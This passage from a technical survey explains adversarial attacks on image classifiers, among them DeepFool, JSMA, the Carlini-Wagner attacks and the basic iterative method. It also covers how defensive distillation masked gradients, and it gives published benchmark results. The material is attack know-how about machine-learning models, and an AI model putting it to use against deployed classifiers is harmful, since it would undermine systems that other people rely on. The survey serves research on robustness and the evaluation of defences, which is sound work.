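| A | 2 | (3, 4) | 2/5 = 0.4 | 2/7 ≈ 0.29 |
| B | 1 | (1, 0) | 1/1 = 1 | 1/1 = 1 |

A's boundary is closer even though B has the closer score, because A's gap closes five times as fast. The L2 step towards A is (0.24, 0.32), which closes the gap exactly, since 3 × 0.24 + 4 × 0.32 = 2.

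For other norms, DeepFool divides the gap by the dual norm of the gradient difference. In L∞, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute slopes, 3 + 4 = 7, and the best step raises both entries by 2/7. The choice of norm can change which class is nearest. A third rival with a gap of 1.9 and a gradient difference of (5, 0) would be 0.38 away in both norms. It would be closer than A in L2 but farther in L∞.

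### From a flat boundary to a network

The boundaries of a neural network are curved, so DeepFool repeats the linear calculation:

1. Compute the logits and their gradients at the current image.
2. Treat the logits as linear and find the nearest boundary.
3. Move to the point where that boundary would be.
4. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise, start again from the new image.

The final perturbation is the sum of all the steps. In the experiments of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, fewer than three steps were usually enough.

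The steps often converge to a point on the boundary, where two classes tie and the label may not have changed. DeepFool therefore multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02, which pushes the image just across the boundary. In the example above, the L2 distance would grow from 0.4 to 0.408.

For two classes, DeepFool is a form of Newton's method, a standard way to find where a function equals zero. With one variable, Newton's method moves from x to the point where the tangent line crosses zero, x − f(x)/f′(x). DeepFool's formula reduces to this when the image has a single entry. With more entries, the tangent is a plane that crosses zero at infinitely many points, and DeepFool moves to the closest one.

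DeepFool, like Newton's method, finds a zero of the score, but not necessarily the nearest one. For example, if the score is f = 1 − x₁ − x₂² and the search starts at (0, 0), the slope there is −1 along x₁ and 0 along x₂. DeepFool therefore moves only along x₁ and reaches the boundary at (1, 0), a distance of 1. The nearest boundary point is about (0.5, 0.71), at a distance of 0.87. DeepFool misses it because the slope along x₂ is zero at the starting point, although x₂ affects the score further out. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged that their greedy search does not guarantee the smallest perturbation, but believed that it came close in practice.

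*Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) identifies another source of error. The shortest perturbation must meet the boundary at a right angle, but DeepFool's perturbation is a sum of steps along different gradients, so it may not. The paper proposes SuperDeepFool, which adds a projection that turns the perturbation towards the right angle. This doesn't rule out every poor solution, because a perturbation can meet the boundary at a right angle and still be too long, as DeepFool's does in the example with x₂².

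DeepFool also starts from the model's predicted label, correct or not. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, points out that if the model already misclassifies an image, crossing the nearest boundary may correct the mistake.

### What DeepFool measured

The table gives the average relative perturbation for six networks, with the time per image in brackets. The two ImageNet networks ran on a graphics card and the others on a laptop.

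| Network | Dataset | DeepFool | FGSM | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 0.20 (110 ms) | 1.0 (20 ms) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
| Fully connected | MNIST | 0.11 (50 ms) | 0.39 (10 ms) | 0.12 (over 2 s) |
| Network in Network | CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1,100 ms) | 0.12 (180 ms) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.030 (220 ms) | 0.13 (50 ms) | 0.039 (over 7 s) |
| CaffeNet | ImageNet | 0.0027 (510 ms) | 0.035 (50 ms) | not run |
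| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 0.0019 (800 ms) | 0.047 (80 ms) | not run |

DeepFool changed GoogLeNet's prediction with a perturbation about one five-hundredth the size of the image, while FGSM needed one 25 times larger. On the MNIST LeNet, FGSM's perturbation was as large as the image itself. DeepFool found slightly smaller perturbations than L-BFGS and ran at least 30 times faster on every network tested.

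The comparison disadvantages FGSM in two ways. The table measures perturbations in L2, but FGSM is designed for L∞. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also used a single ε for FGSM across the whole dataset, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of the images, so FGSM changed many images more than necessary. In L∞, FGSM's perturbations on the four smaller networks were two to three times as large as DeepFool's, compared with roughly four to five times in L2.

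An inaccurate measurement can also mislead researchers who train on adversarial examples. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained the four smaller networks for five more passes through the data, on adversarial images only. Training on DeepFool images increased the measured robustness of the MNIST networks by about 50% and slightly reduced the test error of all four networks. Training on FGSM images raised the test error of Network in Network from 11.5% to 21.2% and sometimes made networks less robust, probably because FGSM's perturbations were too large. On MNIST, a large enough perturbation can turn one digit into another. Doubling or tripling DeepFool's perturbations also made the training less effective.

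Goodfellow and colleagues kept clean images in the training loss, so these results do not contradict the gains they reported. The 50% figure probably makes DeepFool look better than it is, because DeepFool was used both to generate the training images and to measure the result.

### DeepFool against later attacks

Stronger attacks soon showed that DeepFool often greatly overestimated the distance to the nearest decision boundary. In Carlini and Wagner's comparison, DeepFool's average L2 distance was 0.85 on CIFAR-10 and 0.91 on ImageNet, while their own L2 attack averaged 0.17 and 0.32.

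DeepFool is among the weakest attacks in AttackBench. Cinà and colleagues score each attack out of 100 by how close its perturbations come to the smallest found by any attack in the benchmark. Averaged over five CIFAR-10 models, the Foolbox library's version of DeepFool scores 40.6 in L2 and 46.8 in L∞, while the best attacks score 92.9 and 97.6.

The average combines very different results across models. DeepFool scores 67.2 in L2 on an ordinary network, 50.0 and 27.1 on two adversarially trained ones, and only 0.9 on a network whose defence makes gradients unreliable. DeepFool divides the gap by the length of the gradient, so a misleading gradient can make it take a large step in the wrong direction.

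The scores also don't reflect how little computation DeepFool uses. The benchmark allows each attack 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, and the leading attacks use most of them. The original DeepFool code needs about 28 on the ordinary network. A single-step gradient attack uses about 60 on the same network, because the benchmark repeats it at different perturbation sizes to find the smallest that works, and it scores only 45.5. DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, whereas later minimum-norm attacks go on to shrink the perturbation.

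The implementation also affects the results. On the same network, the version in another library, ART, used all 2,000 passes, scored 47.9 and fooled the model on 78% of the images, while the original code fooled it on 96%.

Later attacks are more accurate than DeepFool, but some still use its geometry. For example, some attacks that use only the predicted label estimate the boundary's direction from queries and then treat the boundary as a hyperplane, as DeepFool does.

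### One perturbation for many images

DeepFool computes a separate perturbation for each image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) used it to build a single perturbation v that changes the label of most images. The attacker sets a limit on the norm of v and a target for the fooling rate, the share of images whose label changes.

The algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of training images. If adding v already changes an image's label, it moves on to the next image. Otherwise, it runs DeepFool from the perturbed image to find the smallest extra change that would cross the boundary, adds that change to v, and projects v back into the norm ball if it has grown too large. An update for one image can stop v from fooling an earlier one, so the algorithm makes several passes through the set until the fooling rate reaches the target.

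With 10,000 ImageNet training images, ten per class, and an L∞ limit of 10/255, the fooling rate on new images ranged from 77.8% for VGG-19 to 93.7% for VGG-F. The limit is 2.5 times the 4/255 that later became common, but the perturbation was still hard to see. Even 500 training images, fewer than one per class, were enough to fool GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new images. The perturbation computed for VGG-19 also changed between 54% and 74% of the labels on five other networks.

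Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found a single perturbation, with an L2 norm of 2,000 on the 0–255 scale, that fooled CaffeNet on 85% of ImageNet images. Random noise of the same size fooled it on 10%. This suggests that the decision boundaries near different images face in related directions. If the directions were unrelated, a universal perturbation would have to be about as large as random noise that changes the label, which for ImageNet means a norm of around 20,000.

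To find out what the boundaries had in common, they computed the smallest perturbation that fooled the network on each of many images. Each of these perturbations is roughly perpendicular to the nearby boundary, and most of them lay close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image space. A random perturbation of norm 2,000 drawn from the subspace's 100 most important dimensions fooled the network on nearly 38% of new images, almost four times the rate for ordinary noise. The shared subspace therefore explains part of the effect, and the rest comes from the algorithm's choice of a good direction within it.

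Training VGG-F on universal perturbations helped only a little. After five more passes through the data, with one of ten such perturbations added to about half the images, the fooling rate of a newly computed perturbation fell from 93.7% to 76.2%. A second round of this training raised the rate to 80.0%.

*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes a later method that needs only a few images and another that needs none, and *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026) uses evolutionary search, which needs no gradients. The original method is still used outside image classification. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) applies it to models that identify radio transmitters, with DeepFool as the inner step because it finds the boundary effectively and always gives the same result.

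### JSMA: changing as few pixels as possible

DeepFool's formula does not cover L0. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced an attack for L0, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). This targeted attack changes a few pixels completely and leaves the rest unchanged.

JSMA scores pairs of pixels using the Jacobian, a table of slopes that shows how each of the network's outputs responds to each pixel. Let α be the sum of a pair's two slopes for the target class, and β the sum of its slopes for all other classes. A pair qualifies if α is positive and β is negative, so that brightening both pixels raises the target class's output and lowers the combined output of the other classes. JSMA picks the qualifying pair with the largest α × |β|, turns both pixels fully white, recomputes the Jacobian and repeats. It stops when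 the network predicts the target class or when it reaches a limit on the number of changed pixels.

Papernot and colleagues scored pairs of pixels because very few single pixels both raise the target class and lower the others. In their example, one pixel has a slope of 5 for the target and 0.1 for the other classes, so it fails because the others rise slightly. Another has slopes of −0.5 and −6 and fails because the target falls. Together they have α = 4.5 for the target and β = −5.9 for the other classes, so the pair easily meets both conditions.

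Papernot et al. tested JSMA on a LeNet network with 30,000 MNIST digits, trying to get each digit misclassified as each of the nine wrong classes. When JSMA could change at most 14.5% of the pixels, 97.1% of the 270,000 attempts succeeded. Successful attempts changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 out of 784, and each took less than a second. A version that turned pixels black succeeded only 64.7% of the time.

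The changes are easy to see, so Papernot and colleagues asked people recruited online to read the digits. Participants correctly classified 95.3% of unaltered digits and about 90% of altered digits with up to 14.29% of their pixels changed. When more pixels were changed, accuracy dropped to 71%.

JSMA is greedy and never restores a pixel it has changed, so it may use more pixels than necessary. Its score also gives every rival class equal weight. Carlini and Wagner note that if brightening a pixel raises the target's logit by 10 but raises the least likely class by 15, JSMA rejects the pixel, even though the classifier is very unlikely to predict that class. *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (2018) offers more flexible versions, including one that does not need a target class.

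The search over pairs also makes JSMA impractical for large images, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of entries. An MNIST image has 306,936 pairs. Images for the ImageNet network that Carlini and Wagner attacked have 268,203 entries, which gives about 117,000 times as many pairs. They estimated that each step of the attack would take roughly 2³⁶ operations, or 69 billion. Searching single pixels instead would be feasible, but the success rate then fell sharply, and they recorded JSMA as failing on every ImageNet image.

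## 2016–2017: the Carlini–Wagner attacks

### Defensive distillation

In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed a defence against JSMA, the attack they had introduced the same year. Distillation trains one network on the outputs of another, normally to compress a large network into a smaller one. Defensive distillation uses the same architecture for both networks and aims to make the second harder to attack.

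Both networks divide the logits by a constant, the temperature T, before applying the softmax. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. At T = 20, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, instead of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 1. The defender proceeds in four steps:

1. Train a first network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature.
2. Run it on the training images and record its probabilities, the soft labels.
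3. Train a second network on the soft labels at the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and put the second network into use.

Soft labels carry more information than ordinary ones. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1", so the second network learns that the two digits look alike. Papernot and colleagues hoped the extra information would stop the network from fitting its training images too tightly.

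They tested the defence with JSMA on 100 images from each dataset, targeting each of the nine wrong classes in turn and allowing at most 112 changed values per image. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| Distillation, T = 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| Distillation, T = 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| Distillation, T = 10 | 6.78% | 47.56% |
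| Distillation, T = 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Accuracy on clean images fell by at most about 1.4 percentage points at any temperature. The following July, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) that the defence also worked against FGSM.

Papernot and colleagues attributed the result to smaller gradients. If the logits stay the same, a higher temperature T makes the probabilities respond less to each pixel. The defender sets T back to 1 before using the network, but Papernot and colleagues expected the lower sensitivity to remain in its weights. Their measurements seemed to confirm this. At T = 100, the average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for the undistilled network.

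### The logit-margin loss

Carlini and Wagner doubted that the adversarial examples had gone, and built three stronger attacks to look for them, one each for L2, L0 and L∞. All three are targeted minimum-norm attacks. Like the L-BFGS attack, the L2 version replaces the condition on the label with a penalty:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ) over δ, subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

The function f falls as the image approaches the target class t. The constant c multiplies f, so a larger c puts more weight on fooling the model. In the L-BFGS attack, c instead multiplies the size of the perturbation.

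The L-BFGS attack used cross-entropy for f. Carlini and Wagner compared cross-entropy with six alternatives on 1,000 MNIST attacks. The results below are for random target classes, and the distances are averages over successful attacks only.

| Objective | Success | Mean L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| f₁: cross-entropy | 100% | 4.35 |
| f₂: highest other probability minus the target's, or 0 if negative | 44% | 3.22 |
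| f₃: smoothed version of f₂ | 44% | 3.47 |
| f₄: 0.5 minus the target's probability, or 0 if negative | 55% | 4.03 |
| f₅: based on the logarithm of the target's probability | 100% | 3.58 |
| f₆: highest other logit minus the target's, or 0 if negative | 100% | 3.47 |
| f₇: smoothed version of f₆ | 100% | 3.53 |

The probability margin, f₂, has the shortest average distance only because it failed on more than half the attacks, presumably the harder ones. With the hardest target for each image, its success rate dropped to 18%, while the logit margin, f₆, still succeeded every time.

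Carlini and Wagner chose f₆ and added a confidence parameter, κ:

f(x′) = max(max_{i≠t} zᵢ − z_t, −κ)

If the target's logit is 2 and the highest other logit is 9, the loss is 7, and it falls as the gap closes. With κ = 0, the loss reaches its minimum when the two logits tie, and after that the optimiser can only reduce the size of the perturbation. With κ = 5, the loss keeps falling until the target leads by 5, which gives a larger perturbation and a more confident mistake.

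### Why the slope of the loss matters

The choice of f matters because the attack uses one value of c for the whole search. A small step adds its length to the distance and reduces f by that length times the slope of f. If the attack minimises plain distance, the step lowers the total only when c times the slope is greater than 1. If it minimises squared distance, the first steps add almost nothing to the distance term, but the same trade-off soon appears. A single c can therefore balance the two terms only if the slope of f stays roughly constant.

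Carlini and Wagner found that the target class's logit rises almost linearly from an image to its adversarial version. The target's probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, almost flat at the original image and steep near the decision boundary. For example, if the correct class starts 14 logits ahead in a two-class model, narrowing the gap to 13 raises the target's probability by less than 0.001 percentage points, while narrowing it from 1 to 0 raises the probability from 27% to 50%.

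| Objective | Slope per logit at the start | Slope at the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Target's probability, as in f₄ | 0.0000008 | 0.25 |
| Cross-entropy of the correct class | 0.0000008 | 0.5 |
| Logit margin | 1 | 1 |

With either of the first two objectives, c must be around a million before the optimiser makes any progress, but near the boundary that value is hundreds of thousands of times too large. The optimiser then moves in whatever direction changes the label fastest, regardless of distance. Carlini and Wagner found that f₄ needed an average c of 10⁶. For cross-entropy, they measured an average slope of 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, a ratio of about half a million.

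These slopes are for the cross-entropy of the correct class, which an untargeted attacker tries to raise. The cross-entropy of the target class, −ln p_t, has a slope close to 1 at the start of the example and 0.5 at the boundary, so the argument doesn't show that a targeted attack should avoid it. (The printed formula for f₁ names the target class, but its minus sign makes sense only for the correct class.) Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst of the seven objectives, but in their table the attacks using it reached every target, with an average distance 25% longer than with the logit margin.

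### From the loss to a working attack

The best c is usually the smallest one that still produces the target label. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. Above 1 it always succeeded, but with larger perturbations than necessary. The attack chooses c for each image by binary search, raising it after a failure and lowering it after a success. In the comparison of objectives, Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of this search with 10,000 gradient steps each, or 200,000 steps per image and target, although 1,000 steps per round were usually almost as good. They used Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each variable. Two simpler optimisers gave equally good results but took longer.

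The attack must also keep every pixel value between 0 and 1. Clipping the image after each step can confuse an optimiser such as Adam, which relies on its previous steps. Clipping inside the loss function creates flat regions, where a value has gone past the limit and no slope leads it back. Carlini and Wagner instead wrote each pixel value as

xᵢ + δᵢ = (tanh(wᵢ) + 1) / 2

and optimised w. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, any w gives a valid image. In practice, the choice made little difference to the logit margin: the mean distance was 3.47 with tanh, 3.41 with clipping after each step and 4.11 with clipping inside the loss.

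Image files store whole brightness levels, so the attack ends by rounding each value to the nearest level. Rounding hardly affects FGSM at ε = 0.1, which moves each value by about 25 levels. The Carlini–Wagner perturbations are much smaller, and any change of less than half a level disappears. If the rounded image no longer fools the model, a greedy search adjusts one value at a time until it does. This repair never failed in Carlini and Wagner's tests, and all their success rates are for rounded images.

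Gradient descent can still end in a local minimum. To reduce this risk, the attack can restart from several random points around the original image, no further from it than the closest adversarial example found so far.

### The L0 and L∞ versions

L0 has no useful gradient, because a pixel counts fully however slightly it changes. The L0 attack therefore uses the L2 attack to find out which pixels it can do without:

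1. Run the L2 attack on all the pixels that may still change.
2. Multiply each pixel's change by the slope of f at the result, to estimate how much that pixel contributed.
3. Restore the pixel that contributed least and freeze it at its original value.
4. Repeat until the L2 attack fails, then keep the last success.

The Carlini–Wagner L0 attack runs the L2 attack repeatedly, and after each run it freezes the pixels estimated to contribute least to the misclassification. Each run starts from the previous solution, which avoids most of the computation. JSMA works in the opposite direction, starting with no changed pixels and adding more. Freezing the pixel with the smallest change is simpler than estimating contributions, but it left 1.5 times as many changed pixels.

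The L∞ norm does have a gradient, but only along the largest entry. Suppose the two largest changes are 0.50 and 0.49. The optimiser reduces the first and is free to increase the second, then does the reverse, and the norm hardly falls. Carlini and Wagner replaced the norm with a penalty on every entry above a threshold τ:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + Σᵢ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0)

The threshold τ starts at 1. Whenever the attack succeeds with every change below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and tries again from the current solution. It stops when it can no longer succeed with every change below τ.

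### Results against earlier attacks

The next table gives the average perturbation for a random target class, with success rates in brackets where they are below 100%. For JSMA, it shows the better of two versions. The iterative attack takes repeated FGSM steps.

| Norm | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Carlini–Wagner | 16 | 13 | 410 |
| L0 | JSMA | 45 | 58 | (0%) |
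| L2 | Carlini–Wagner | 1.76 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| L∞ | Carlini–Wagner | 0.16 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| L∞ | FGSM | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |
| L∞ | Iterative FGSM | 0.19 | 0.014 | 0.01 (99%) |

The MNIST distance of 1.76 is about half the 3.47 reported for the same attack in the comparison of objectives, so the two tables are not comparable.

DeepFool cannot be used to target a chosen class, so Carlini and Wagner compared it with their L2 attack's results for the easiest target class. On MNIST, the average distance was 2.11 for DeepFool and 1.36 for their attack.

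The L∞ attack improved on earlier work much less than the other two attacks did. With the easiest target class on CIFAR-10, its average perturbation was 0.0092, larger than the iterative attack's 0.0078, although the paper states that the new attacks were never worse. On ImageNet, when any wrong class counted as success, all three L∞ attacks changed the label with an average perturbation of 0.004, or one brightness level out of 255. When the target was the least likely class, the Carlini–Wagner attack needed about 2.6 levels, the iterative attack needed 7.7, and FGSM always failed.

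The L2 and L∞ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, although no attack took more than a few minutes per image. Later minimum-norm attacks avoid much of this computation.

### How distillation hid the gradient

Training at T = 100 divides the logits by 100 before the softmax, so the network learns logits about 100 times larger to compensate. The absolute values of an image's logits added up to an average of 5.8 on a standard MNIST network and 482 on the distilled one.

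When the defender sets T back to 1, the large logits remain. A gap of 5 between two classes has become 500, and the losing class gets a probability of about 10⁻²¹⁷. The smallest positive number in standard 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds this probability to zero, and usually the gradient too. L-BFGS, DeepFool and FGSM then have no gradient to follow. The tiny gradients that Papernot and colleagues had measured came from this saturation, and the decision boundary could be as close to the inputs as before.

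Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, first showed this by repairing JSMA. They divided the logits by T before the softmax, which restored the gradient, and slightly changed the rule for choosing pixels. The repaired attack reached its target on 96.4% of attempts against a distilled MNIST network, changing 36 pixels on average. Against an undistilled network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. They had tuned the attack to distilled networks, so the comparison does not show that distillation made the network easier to attack.

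Their three new attacks needed no such repair. Multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't move the decision boundary, and the search for c can compensate by choosing a value 100 times smaller. Carlini and Wagner report that all three attacks succeeded on every image. The table compares average perturbations for random targets.

| Norm | MNIST, standard | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, distilled |
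|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no robustness. Their results support this better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, where distillation increased the average L2 and L∞ distances between original and adversarial images by about 80%. Those distances were still small. For the easiest target class, the L2 attack on the distilled CIFAR-10 network changed images by an average of 0.36, which is within the usual budget of 0.5.

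The distillation temperature made no difference either. Across MNIST networks trained at temperatures from 1 to 100, the correlation between temperature and the L2 attack's average distance was −0.05. Dividing the logits by T did not make FGSM work on distilled networks, and this result remained unexplained.

A second way to break the defence doesn't use its gradients. Carlini and Wagner attacked an ordinary network and tried the resulting images on a distilled one. Images that barely fool the first network often fail to fool the second, so Carlini and Wagner raised κ so that the first network would misclassify the images more confidently. Between two ordinary MNIST networks, nearly all the images transferred once κ reached about 20, but the distilled network required a κ of 40. They recommended this as a test for any new defence, since it works even if the defence blocks gradients completely.

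Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, accepted that attackers could evade the original defence and attributed this partly to gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples. Their revised version keeps the temperature at 1. It runs the first network repeatedly with random neurons switched off to measure its uncertainty about each training image, then trains the second network to put uncertain inputs in an extra "outlier" class. Accuracy on MNIST was 97.28%, compared with 98.41% without the defence. The revised defence caught or corrected many adversarial examples, but a Carlini–Wagner-style attack still succeeded with κ between 2 and 2.5. Papernot and McDaniel called their evaluation preliminary.

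*Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* (2025) revisits training at high temperatures. It reports strong robustness against iterative gradient attacks and links this to small gradients with no clear direction. Small gradients are weak evidence of robustness, because the distilled networks of 2015 also had them and the Carlini–Wagner attacks still succeeded.

### EAD: an L1 attack

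Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, extended the L2 attack to L1, which had received little attention. Their elastic-net attack keeps the logit-margin loss and adds a second penalty:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂², subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

With β = 0, this is the Carlini–Wagner L2 problem. A larger β favours perturbations that leave many entries unchanged, because the L1 penalty pushes small changes toward zero as strongly as large ones, while the squared L2 penalty pushes less strongly as the change shrinks.

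The tanh substitution works poorly here. When Chen and colleagues raised β from 0 to 0.01 on MNIST, the average L1 distance stayed at about 22, so they dropped tanh and added a shrinkage step after each gradient step. Any entry within β of its original value returns to that value, and every other entry moves β closer to it. With β = 0.001, for example, a change of 0.0005 disappears and a change of 0.1 becomes 0.099. With this method, raising β to 0.01 reduced the average L1 distance to 13.6.

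Both attacks succeeded on every image in the main comparison, which used random targets and β = 0.001. In this comparison, EAD returned the successful image with the smallest L1 distance.

| Dataset | Attack | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner L2 | 22.5 | 1.97 | 0.51 |
| MNIST | EAD | 14.1 | 2.21 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner L2 | 13.6 | 0.39 | 0.044 |
| CIFAR-10 | EAD | 6.1 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
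| ImageNet | Carlini–Wagner L2 | 232 | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| ImageNet | EAD | 40.9 | 1.60 | 0.29 |

On CIFAR-10, the L2 attack's perturbations are, on average, just over the usual L1 budget of 12, while EAD needs only half that budget. An evaluator who tested L1 robustness with the L2 attack would therefore seriously overestimate it.

EAD's images also transferred better to distilled networks. On MNIST, a distilled network assigned up to 99% of them to their target class, compared with at most 88% for the Carlini–Wagner attack. The 88% is lower than the 100% that Carlini and Wagner had reported for κ = 40. Chen and colleagues suggest that the shrinkage step helps by removing unnecessary small changes.

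The logit-margin loss is still in use. ZOO, for instance, minimises it using only the model's scores. *Fast LapSum* (2026) uses it in an L0 attack that changes at most K pixels. The attack learns a score and a replacement colour for every pixel, then repaints the K pixels with the highest scores. Choosing the top K has no useful gradient, so the attack computes gradients through a smooth approximation. Much of the rest follows the 2016 design. Adam minimises the loss, a sigmoid (equivalent to the tanh formula) keeps the colours valid, and an attack counts as successful only if it still works after the colours are rounded to 256 levels.

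### RisingAttacK: choosing several predictions at once

An ordered top-K attack controls the model's first K choices and their order, whereas an ordinary targeted attack controls only the first choice. For example, it might make a model rank "car", "tree" and "table" as the three most likely labels for a photograph of a dog. This could matter for systems that use the whole ranking, such as recommenders. *Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks* (2019) introduced the problem and used a modified Carlini–Wagner attack as one of its baselines. *QuadAttacK* later improved on both that paper's method and the modified Carlini–Wagner attack by finding a change in the network's last internal layer that produces the chosen ranking, then translating it back into pixels.

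RisingAttacK, which Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu (2025) introduced in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations*, works directly on the image. The attacker wants the logits to satisfy

z_{t₁} > z_{t₂} > … > z_{t_K} > every other logit

Like DeepFool, RisingAttacK treats the logits as linear around the current image, looks for the smallest step that meets its conditions, and repeats. DeepFool has a formula for that step because it deals with one boundary at a time. RisingAttacK has to meet many conditions at once, so it solves a quadratic program, which minimises a squared distance under linear constraints.

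For ImageNet, this program would have 150,528 variables and 999 constraints. RisingAttacK first reduces the number of constraints by keeping only the targets' logits, a limited number of others and one extra term. It then applies singular value decomposition to the table of slopes to find the few directions in image space that affect the ranking. The attack searches only for the best combination of these directions, because the others make the perturbation longer without helping. It looks for the shortest step from the current image until it finds the right ranking, then minimises the distance from the original image.

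The published derivation multiplies both sides of a set of inequalities by a rotation matrix, which in general does not preserve them, so a solution to the reduced program may violate the original constraints. The reported success rates do not depend on this step, because only images that produce the required ranking count as successes.

Paniagua and colleagues compared the attack with QuadAttacK on 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks, with random targets. The table shows some of the results with 60 steps per attack. (The paper's table appears to have its L1 and L2 headings swapped, since an L1 norm can't be smaller than the L2 norm of the same perturbation.)

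| Network | K | RisingAttacK success | RisingAttacK L2 | QuadAttacK success | QuadAttacK L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 99.9% | 0.61 | 99.96% | 1.44 |
| ResNet-50 | 20 | 83.1% | 3.7 | 83.4% | 10.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 30 | 66.4% | 7.0 | 20.8% | 11.8 |
| ViT-B | 5 | 57.1% | 1.2 | 99.8% | 3.6 |
| ViT-B | 30 | 95.3% | 9.7 | 32.7% | 9.7 |

For the top 20 predictions of ResNet-50 (K = 20), RisingAttacK and QuadAttacK succeeded about equally often, but RisingAttacK's perturbations were less than half as large. Their average L∞ size was 0.028, just under 8/255. RisingAttacK's advantage in success rate is clearest at K = 30, but it is also much slower there, taking 43 seconds per image on ViT-B compared with 5 for QuadAttacK.

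For the top five predictions of ViT-B, RisingAttacK failed on 43% of attempts and QuadAttacK on almost none. The paper's combined score still favours RisingAttacK there by a factor of 1.8, because it multiplies the ratio of success rates by the ratio of perturbation sizes. The sizes are averages over successful attacks only, so failing on the hardest images can improve an attack's average.

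## 2016–2018: repeated gradient steps and hidden gradients

The Carlini–Wagner attacks can take thousands of gradient steps per image, while FGSM takes one and often fails to find an adversarial example. Between 2016 and 2018, researchers settled on an attack that repeats the FGSM step up to a few dozen times inside a fixed norm ball. It became the usual way to test defences and to train robust models. Several new defences seemed to resist it, but most had only made the gradient useless to an attacker.

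### The basic iterative method

FGSM computes the slopes once, at the original image, and then moves every entry by the full budget. If the slopes change along the way, it can end up in the wrong corner of the norm ball. Suppose that changing two inputs by δ₁ and δ₂ gives a classifier the score

1 − δ₁ + 0.25δ₂ − δ₁δ₂

and that the label changes when the score falls below zero. The slopes at the start are −1 and 0.25. With a budget of 0.7, FGSM therefore raises the first input by 0.7 and lowers the second by 0.7, and the score only falls to 0.615. An attack with steps of 0.1 begins in the same direction. But the slope for the second input is 0.25 − δ₁, which turns negative once δ₁ passes 0.25, so from the fourth step the attack raises both inputs. After 13 steps it reaches (0.7, 0.7), where the score is −0.015 and the label has changed.

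Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, called this approach the basic iterative method:

x₀ = x, xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α · sign(gₖ))

Here gₖ is the gradient of the loss at the current image xₖ, and Clip brings every pixel value back to within ε of the original and into the valid range. Kurakin and colleagues moved each value by one brightness level per step. The number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 20 steps when ε is 16 levels.

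They also tried a targeted version, because ImageNet has many similar classes and an untargeted attack may only change one breed of sled dog into another. The least-likely-class method instead targets the class to which the model gives the lowest probability, by stepping against the gradient of that class's loss.

On all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, FGSM halved the accuracy of an Inception v3 network even at the smallest budgets, but increasing the budget up to 32 levels reduced accuracy little further. The basic iterative method was more effective than FGSM at budgets below 48 levels, and the least-likely-class method made the network misclassify most images even at fairly small budgets.

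### Printed photographs

In all these attacks, the attacker can set exact pixel values. Kurakin and colleagues tested adversarial images that reach the model through a camera. They printed clean and adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the pages by hand with a phone under normal indoor lighting, and used codes in the corners of each page to crop the pictures automatically. The "destruction rate" is the share of successful adversarial images that the model classifies correctly after this process.

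| Attack | ε (levels) | Accuracy, digital | Accuracy, photographed | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 16 | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
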